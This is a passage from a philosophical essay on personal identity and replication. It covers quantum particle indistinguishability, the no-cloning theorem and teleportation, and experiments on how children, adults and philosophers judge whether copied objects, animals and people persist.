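The helium atom also counts against explaining a thing's persistence by the persistence of its parts, as McGinn does for tables. The atom lasts from the capture to the release, and its earlier states cause its later ones, even if there is no fact about which earlier electron is the same as which later one.

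### The argument against particular atoms

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used this physics to argue that personal identity can't depend on having particular atoms. *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* (2008) asks readers to imagine two helium-4 atoms in a balloon instantly changing places. Yudkowsky argues that nothing has happened, because the result is the very same physical configuration. Most people picture two billiard balls and suppose that something has happened, even if nobody could detect it. If there is no such thing as a "particular atom", a person can't consist of particular atoms, and replacing them with others of the same kind can't create a different person.

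The swap has to include everything about the atoms' states. As a reader of the post pointed out, one atom in a balloon may be moving faster than the other, so exchanging only their positions would make a physical difference. Likewise, an exact copy of a molecule in Ruth's thumb must match the original's motion, orientation and vibration. A water molecule with a heavier oxygen nucleus than the original's is not an exact copy.

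Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. If every electron had a hidden serial number that affected nothing, swapping the numbers could not affect whatever makes Ruth feel and say that she is the woman who woke up this morning. Yudkowsky infers that her survival can't depend on the numbers. This doesn't seem to follow, because what causes someone to believe that she has persisted need not be what makes her belief true. A woman who formed by chance a moment ago would say the same thing because of the same kind of brain activity.

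Another reader objected that quantum mechanics doesn't prove that there are no hidden serial numbers, only that physics doesn't need them. Bigaj (2015), in *Exchanging quantum particles*, likewise finds that the result depends on what is supposed to be exchanged. If the particles exchange only their bare thisnesses, no property could reveal the exchange. If they exchange their essential properties, particles of the same kind can sometimes be told apart. Someone who believes in bare thisness can therefore still say that the molecular exchange changes what Ruth is made of, but must then explain why Ruth should care about something that makes no difference to anything else.

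Dieks's reading leaves more room for sameness of matter, because "the molecule that was in the jar this morning" picks out one molecule by its history. Moving that molecule into Ruth's thumb is then a real event. But its history consists of the path it took and the causes that moved it, so anyone who says Ruth needs her original matter is saying she needs matter that reached her body by a certain route. That requirement is coherent, but sameness of matter no longer looks more basic than spatiotemporal and causal continuity.

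The physics bears much less on whether Ruth needs a causal link to her earlier self. Yudkowsky's own account of persistence includes such a link. He holds that a brain's quantum state changes so fast that it has no overlap with its state a nanosecond earlier, and that only information continues, carried by lawful causes from one moment to the next. His account fits the view that causation is necessary for survival, but the argument about helium atoms doesn't support that view, since it applies equally to atoms that a scanner, a demon or pure chance put in place.

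The indistinguishability of particles also does not show that Ruth and a replica standing beside her are one person. Even on the Received View, two electrons still count as two. Even if exchanging the women's particles makes no difference, together they have twice as many particles as Ruth alone.

### Exchange, destruction and creation

*The Gibbs Paradox and the Distinguishability of Identical Particles* (2010) distinguishes two meanings of "exchanging" two particles: a process in which each particle travels to the other's place, and a comparison between two descriptions that no process connects. Swapping x₁ and x₂ in a wave function is an exchange only in the second sense, though the word suggests that the particles move.

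Destroying a particle and creating another is different again. Quantum field theory treats electrons as countable disturbances of a single field. If we remove the only electron in a given state and then add an electron to that state, the result is mathematically identical to the state we started with, and nothing in it marks the electron as new. In nature, though, an electron can't simply vanish, because total electric charge can't change. It can annihilate with a positron, but this produces radiation, which is a trace of what happened.

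A demon who ignored these laws could destroy Ruth's particles and create identical ones in their place without leaving a trace. The state at every moment would be the same as if he had done nothing. That wouldn't prove he had done nothing, because if he put the new particles there without regard to Ruth, they wouldn't depend causally on her earlier states. Merely exchanging identical particles makes no change for Ruth to survive, but destroying and creating them may break the causal chain, so the physics of identical particles can't show that she would survive the demon's replacement.

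### Copying a quantum state

Most of the cases about replicas assume that a machine can copy a person exactly. The no-cloning theorem rules this out for unknown quantum states. Suppose a machine can copy a particle in state A, giving AA, and a particle in state B, giving BB. A particle can also be in a combination of the two, aA + bB, where *a* and *b* are amplitudes. Quantum processes act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine produces

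aAA + bBB

Two copies of the combination would be

(aA + bB)(aA + bB) = a²AA + abAB + abBA + b²BB

These are different unless *a* or *b* is zero, so no machine can copy every state. Measuring the particle first doesn't help, because a single measurement gives A or B, changes the state, and doesn't reveal *a* and *b*. But someone who already knows the state can prepare as many particles in it as she likes.

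Quantum teleportation moves an unknown state without copying it. For a particle with two basic states, such as spin up and spin down, it works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver each take one particle from an entangled pair, which has a joint state that doesn't reduce to a separate state for each particle.
2. The sender measures the original particle together with her half of the pair and gets one of four random results.
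3. She sends the result to the receiver by an ordinary signal.
4. The receiver performs one of four operations, depending on the result, and his particle takes on the state that the original had.

The sender's measurement erases that state from the original particle. Otherwise there would be two copies, which the no-cloning theorem rules out. The message alone contains no information about the state, so someone who intercepted it couldn't use it to build a second copy.

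Parfit's teletransporter differs from quantum teleportation because its scanner makes a record that any number of machines can use. If quantum teleportation could move a whole person, it would be closer to Nozick's transfer of brain patterns, and the argument from two replicas would not apply to either. But quantum teleportation would still fail Zimmerman's test for immanent causation, for the same reason Parfit's machine does.

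### How exact a copy must be

If a copy of Ruth must match her at the quantum level, the no-cloning theorem rules out a machine that scans her, leaves her as she was and builds an exact copy on Mars. It also rules out a machine that destroys her and builds two exact copies. The theorem forbids a procedure that can copy whatever state it is given, but two things can still be in the same state, as two helium atoms often are. An exact copy of Ruth could therefore arise by chance, or be made by a creator who happened to choose her state.

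This makes some puzzle cases physically impossible but doesn't answer the questions they raise. Someone who says that identity *consists* in having a certain quantum state still has to explain why a chance duplicate wouldn't be Ruth. The theorem also doesn't rule out the division of an amoeba or a brain, since division doesn't copy the original's quantum state.

A replica could probably preserve a mind without matching the brain's exact quantum state. Warmth, breathing and thought all change the exact quantum state of Ruth's brain, and she survives those changes. If memory and character depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, a scanner would need to record only those features, with errors smaller than the changes a brain ordinarily undergoes. The no-cloning theorem doesn't limit the copying of such information, so the puzzles about rival replicas would arise again.

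### A theory of identity based on no-cloning

The limit on copying would matter more if a mind depended on delicate quantum states. Gambini and Pullin (2025), in *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism*, build a theory of personal identity on the idea that it does. On their account, a later person is Ruth if her brain's organisation develops causally from Ruth's and her experiences and choices continue Ruth's. They describe the physical side of these experiences and choices as a sequence of states in an entangled system inside the brain. The quantum information must continue, but the matter that carries it can change. They therefore accept that a person could survive teleportation, and use no-cloning to argue that she could never have two successors.

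The theory needs several assumptions that no-cloning doesn't supply. One is panprotopsychism, the view that all physical things have some inner aspect from which consciousness can arise. Another is that the brain contains an entangled system that lasts long enough and affects how neurons fire. This is a demanding assumption, because contact with the surroundings quickly destroys most entanglement at room temperature. Gambini and Pullin mention the physicist Matthew Fisher's proposal that clusters called Posner molecules could provide such a system, and they accept that their theory fails without one. They also think that a person's choices are more than random quantum events.

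Knight (2019), in *Killing Science Fiction*, argues that every conscious state uniquely determines its history from an earlier one. If this is right, no conscious state could be copied, repeated or newly created, and even a perfect duplicate of Ruth that arose by chance could not share her state of mind. This claim is stronger than the no-cloning theorem, which allows two things with different histories to be in the same state.

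Gambini and Pullin also apply their theory to a divided brain. They say the entangled system either stays in one half, so only that half can continue Ruth, or extends across both, so the division destroys it. But on their own account, the system's state changes whenever Ruth perceives or decides something, and she survives those changes. They require each change to go with an event in the brain, and a surgeon's cut is also such an event. They would need to explain why the cut ends the sequence when the other events don't.

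## What people judge when things and persons are copied

Most of the arguments about Ruth depend on someone's judgement about an imagined case, and these judgements conflict. Scaltsas and van Inwagen seem to disagree even about a child's rebuilt toy blocks. Philosophers usually consult their own judgement and assume that others share it. Psychologists have tested such assumptions by asking children, students and paid online volunteers about similar stories.

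### A lion called Fred

In a 2006 article, *Tracing the Identity of Objects*, Lance Rips, Sergey Blok and George Newman proposed that people judge identity by something like Nozick's closest continuer theory. Rips explains the proposal in the Association for Psychological Science's *Straat Science*. The strips of a shredded magazine, for example, are causally connected to the original, but probably not closely enough to count as the same magazine.

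In one experiment that Rips and Hespos (2015) describe in *Divisions of the Physical World*, adults read about a machine that copied an object's particles, destroying the originals, and assembled the copies elsewhere in the same structure. In one story the object was a lion called Fred. When all the particles were copied from Fred, participants judged the new animal to be "still Fred" on more than 90 percent of trials. When some were copied from another lion or a tiger, the figure fell below 50 percent.

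As in teletransportation, none of Fred's matter reaches the new place and no lion travels there, so these participants required neither the original matter nor a continuous path. Sameness of kind wasn't enough for them, since an animal copied partly from a second lion is still a lion. Rips and his colleagues concluded that people care about the causal link between an object's stages, which the copying provides.

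Participants may instead have been responding to likeness, because copying from a second lion weakens the causal link to Fred but also makes the new animal less like him. Asking about a lion that formed by chance and was exactly like Fred would separate the two explanations. Rips's team also found that people make the same sort of comparison where causes play no part, as with a road, whose trunk doesn't cause its branches. Participants looked at Y-shaped maps of roads or rivers and chose which branch, if either, continued the trunk. Their answers depended on how well the better branch continued it and on how far that branch surpassed the other.

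Stories about people can give similar results. Rips and Hespos report experiments in which participants judged that a person could survive the total destruction of her body if her memories continued in a robot or another human body. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) describes a study by Finlay and Starmans about Tom, whose damaged brain heals after he receives brain tissue from a dead donor. Most participants thought that Tom's identity had changed if all the tissue was the donor's, but not if three-quarters of it was. Tom's case resembles Parfit's Combined Spectrum, since the new tissue isn't a duplicate of the old. The answers suggest that most people think identity changes only late in the replacement, but they don't suggest that people believe in an exact boundary.

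### Boats, creatures and rocks

Rips and Hespos report that experimenters have retold the ship of Theseus story with simpler things than a ship. When the original was a starfish-like creature, seven-year-olds and adults thought the one with new parts was the original. When it was a star-shaped paperweight, they chose the one with the old parts.

Rose (2014), in *Persistence through function preservation*, found no such difference between creatures and artefacts, and argued that people judge whether a thing persists by what it is for. Rose analysed the answers of 320 online participants, who each read one story about a man called John who gradually replaces every part of a rowboat, an organism or a rock, keeps the old parts and eventually puts them together. The original boat worked well as a boat, and handling the original organism or rock relieved John's eczema. In some versions, only one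 of the two resulting objects still does this. Two other characters disagree about which object is the original, and participants marked whom they agreed with on a scale from 1 (the object with new parts is the original) to 7 (the object with old parts is the original).

| Original object | No function mentioned | New parts keep the function | Old parts keep the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowboat | 3.75 | 2.79 | 5.03 |
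| Organism | 3.72 | 2.94 | 4.81 |
| Rock | 4.16 | 3.27 | 5.75 |

Function moved the average by about two points or more in every row. When function wasn't mentioned, the averages were close to the midpoint of 4, but the answers were spread about as widely as if every point on the scale had been equally popular, so many people had a clear opinion and disagreed with one another. Rose, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle* that a case like this can be philosophically puzzling only if readers feel inclined to assert two things that seem inconsistent. Averages near the midpoint don't by themselves show that individual readers feel inclined to assert both.

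Surprisingly, function matters even for a rock, which Rose takes as a sign that people see purposes throughout nature. Two more recent experiments suggest another reading. In the first, Zeng and Rips (2025), in *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity*, showed 58 students objects that had split in two and asked how likely each piece was to be the original. Pieces that kept the function got higher ratings, as Rose would predict, but the effect was larger when the function depended on the object's material, as with a candle that burns, than when it depended on shape, as with a tube for pole-jumping. The second experiment, with 32 students, gave the same pattern.

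Zeng and Rips suggest that when part of a candle won't burn, people suspect that its substance has changed. If they are right, people may use function partly as a clue to substance. A reader of Rose's story who learns that only one of the rocks still relieves eczema could reasonably wonder whether the other is made of the same stuff as the original.

### Children and a copied hamster

In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) showed five- and six-year-olds what looked like a copying machine. Hood describes the procedure in HuffPost. The machine was a pair of metal boxes with dials and lights. An experimenter put a toy in one box, the second box buzzed after a few seconds, and both boxes turned out to contain the same kind of toy. The children said without prompting that the machine had copied it.

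Next they met a live hamster. The experimenter told them that it had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth. The children tickled it, showed it a drawing and had someone whisper their names in its ear. After it went through the machine, there were two hamsters, which were actually littermates, and the experimenter asked the children what was true of each.

About a third of the children thought the second hamster had none of the first one's properties. The rest were more likely to think it had the marble, heart and tooth than memories of the drawing, name and tickling. According to Scientific American, about half the children doubted that the hamsters would share memories, and this rose to about 70 percent when the first hamster had a name, Dax. Hood and colleagues think that young children already distinguish minds from bodies and regard individuals as unique.

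One could object that the children were just being sensible, since nobody had tickled the second hamster. The team partly addressed this by comparing the hamster with a digital camera. The children thought the camera's pictures were more likely to reach its duplicate than the hamster's memories were to reach the second hamster. But they could have been right to treat the two differently, because a copied photograph is still a photograph, while a copied memory may be only a quasi-memory.

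The experimenters also did not ask which hamster was the original. Another study with a copying machine comes closer to that question. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* reports that children had no preference for originals over copies of ordinary toys. But a quarter refused to let the experimenters copy the toy they took to bed every night, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. They evidently cared which toy they got, even when the two looked alike.

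Some adults also doubt that copying a body copies the whole mind. In *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, participants thought a duplicate body was less likely to preserve a person's thoughts than her emotions and actions. This makes judgments about teletransportation harder to interpret, because Parfit stipulates that the replica has the traveller's entire psychology. Someone who assumes that the machine leaves some thoughts behind, and answers that the traveller dies, is judging a different case from Parfit's.

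### One person with two successors

Because identity is transitive, two different people cannot both be the original, but participants often answer as if they could. De Freitas and Rips describe a study by Weaver and Turri (2018) in which a teletransporter copies a man named Derek to two planets. One copy hugs his mother on Mars and the other hugs his wife on Venus. Seventy percent of participants said that Derek hugged both women. When an iceberg splits in two, up to about half of participants call both pieces the original. More do so if the experimenter emphasises which piece is *entitled* to be the original, and fewer if the emphasis is on the logic of identity.

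In *Putting your money where your self is*, Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) tested the same idea with money. Participants imagined splitting into two people and divided $100,000 between them. Most gave half to each. De Freitas and Rips treat this as an apparent violation of transitivity, but a follower of Parfit could divide the money equally while believing that she would be neither person. The equal split may show what people care about rather than who they believe they would be.

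De Freitas and Rips suspected that people don't really think of one person as two. In their first experiment, 350 online participants imagined that scientists made a perfect copy of them, and answered "who do you believe is you?" When the original stayed alive and the story didn't describe the copy's point of view, 87 percent chose the original and 13 percent chose both. In other versions, the scientists killed the original, or the story described waking up in the copy's body. A second experiment, with 262 more participants, added different parts of that description to the version in which the original dies.

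| What participants learned about the copy, with the original dead | "The copy" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the copying had worked | 11% | 13% |
| An instruction to imagine being the copy | 26% | 15% |
| That it felt just like them, in a new body | 22% | 27% |
| That it also felt it had just been in the old body | 29% | 32% |

Matter, path and cause are the same in every row, so the copy's relation to the original can't explain the differences in people's answers. A few sentences about how things seem to the copy raised the share of people who identified with it, alone or along with the original, from 24 to 61 percent, though things would seem the same to a copy that formed by chance.

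Even 61 percent is well below the figure for Fred. This may be partly because the lion's particles disappeared during the copying, whereas the scientists make the human copy first and then kill the original, which is closer to Parfit's Branch-Line Case. The wording may also have influenced the answers, since repeatedly referring to "the original you" and "the copy of you" suggests which one is you.

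In the third experiment, 176 people answered once after the original died and again after the scientists revived it. The share choosing the copy alone fell from 32 to 16 percent. Of those who had first chosen the copy, 34 percent kept their answer, 23 percent switched to the original and 41 percent switched to both. De Freitas and Rips emphasise the people who switched to the original, since this suggests that people count only one of the two as the same individual. Such answers also conflict with the only x and y principle, because nothing has happened to the copy. But the larger group who switched to "both" is hard to reconcile with their view.

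De Freitas and Rips then tested how seriously people mean "both". In a new version of Derek's story, he enters a teletransporter at home, two people step out at the houses of his friend and his relative, and his own house is left empty. When asked who Derek is, 62 percent of 138 participants said that both people are. Another 131 participants read that the two return that evening, and 57 percent of them said that both could get into bed with Derek's wife. De Freitas and Rips report that thinking about practical matters significantly reduced such answers. Their statistical model takes the other answers into account, but a five-point gap between groups of this size could easily arise by chance, and a majority still chose "both".

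In the last experiment, participants imagined undergoing the split themselves and experiencing both houses at once. Only 26 percent of 103 people felt that they were two consciousnesses. The others imagined a single consciousness that switched between the scenes, saw them side by side or saw one laid over the other. Yet participants who tried to imagine the split agreed more strongly that they existed at both houses, averaging 78 out of 100, than people who had not tried, who averaged 71. De Freitas and Rips conclude that the answers don't reflect a real conviction that one person can be two.

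That conclusion seems too strong. If Ruth divided, neither successor would have the other's experiences, so a reader who pictures the scenes one at a time may be imagining the case correctly. The participants might also have been predicting that someone about to divide will be at each of the two houses, which Sider's stage theory allows. It would be harder to defend the claim that, after a division, each of the two people *is* Derek in the strict sense.

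### Philosophers on the teletransporter

Philosophers know the logic of identity but still disagree about simpler cases. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers put 30 questions to 931 philosophers at 99 departments for the first PhilPapers survey, which they describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). One question was whether a person survives or dies in a teletransporter that uses new matter. Hicks, in *What philosophers believe today*, reports that 36.2 percent chose survival, 31.1 percent chose death and 32.7 percent gave other answers.

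The 2009 survey had 3,226 respondents, including those outside the target group. Econlib (2009) reports that about 35 percent of them accepted or leaned toward survival, and about 30 percent accepted or leaned toward death. But slightly more respondents accepted death outright (458) than survival (424). Another 14 percent said they didn't know the issue well enough.

The *2020 PhilPapers Survey* covered 1,785 philosophers and 100 questions. This time more respondents chose death (about 40 percent) than survival (about 35 percent). Bourget and Chalmers had broadened the group they surveyed, so the change need not mean that many individuals changed their minds.

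If the question has a right answer, at least about a third of the philosophers in each survey got it wrong. The split fits Parfit's view that the question is empty once we know what the machine does, but it is little evidence for that view by itself, because philosophers also disagree about questions that nobody considers empty.

### What the verdicts are evidence of

Philosophers often defend theories of persistence by claiming that common sense is on their side. Rose's examples include Judith Thomson, who called the theory of temporal parts "crazy metaphysics", and E. J. Lowe, who claimed that any seven-year-old would confirm that a piece of plasticine survives being shaped into a man. These are claims about what people think, so surveys can test them. If most people say that Fred the lion survives teletransportation, a philosopher can't reject that view simply by claiming that everyone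 knows a copied animal is a new one.

It is harder to settle whether such answers tell us anything about identity itself. One argument that they do is that the words in the question "Will Ruth survive?" refer to whatever people use them to refer to. If competent speakers consistently apply "the same person" wherever there is a certain causal link, that is some reason to think that the words pick out persons joined by that link. The argument is more convincing for ships and fleets than for people, because human conventions plausibly help to determine what counts as the same ship or fleet. Olson's objection to Shoemaker applies here, since a whole society could be wrong about whether its members survive a procedure.

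The argument also depends on speakers answering the intended question. *One—But Not the Same* notes that people call two close friends "practically the same person" without meaning that there is only one of them. De Freitas and Rips cite a finding that some participants understand "Theseus's ship" as a description of any ship that Theseus owns, which could fit both ships at once. A researcher who asks only whether the replica is "still the same" may therefore be measuring likeness or ownership.

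Rose objects to relying on the answers even when people understand the question. If people think a rock persists because it keeps its purpose, and rocks have no purposes, then their judgement rests on a mistake. Rose concludes that metaphysicians should ignore ordinary intuitions about persistence. This seems right about judgements that depend on seeing purposes in nature, but Rose's experiment shows only that function affects which of two rivals people choose. It doesn't show that function is why they believe a rowboat survives the replacement of one plank.

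*Object persistence in philosophy and psychology* raises a broader worry, that the mechanisms we use to see objects may also produce our intuitions about persistence. De Freitas and Rips report that infants and adults both have trouble keeping track of a thing that splits in two. If philosophers' reluctance to let one person become two comes from the same source, it might just reflect how vision works. The logical argument against two Ruths doesn't depend on vision, though. And because the visual system evolved among objects that usually follow continuous paths, it may be a good guide to ordinary cases, but it didn't evolve in a world with replicators.

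*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* traces the worry about bias to a 1970 paper by Bernard Williams. One story in that paper leads readers to think that a person goes where her psychology goes, and another leads them to think that she stays with her body. Readers who accept both verdicts can't be right both times if personal identity has only one criterion. They might be right if it has more than one, or if the stories differ in some way that matters. But anyone who uses one verdict as evidence has to explain the other.

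None of this justifies discarding every ordinary judgement. The argument from turnover depends on one, the belief that a woman of eighty is the same person as the girl in her class photograph. People hold that belief however one phrases the question, but their answers about a copied person change when the story mentions how the copy feels.
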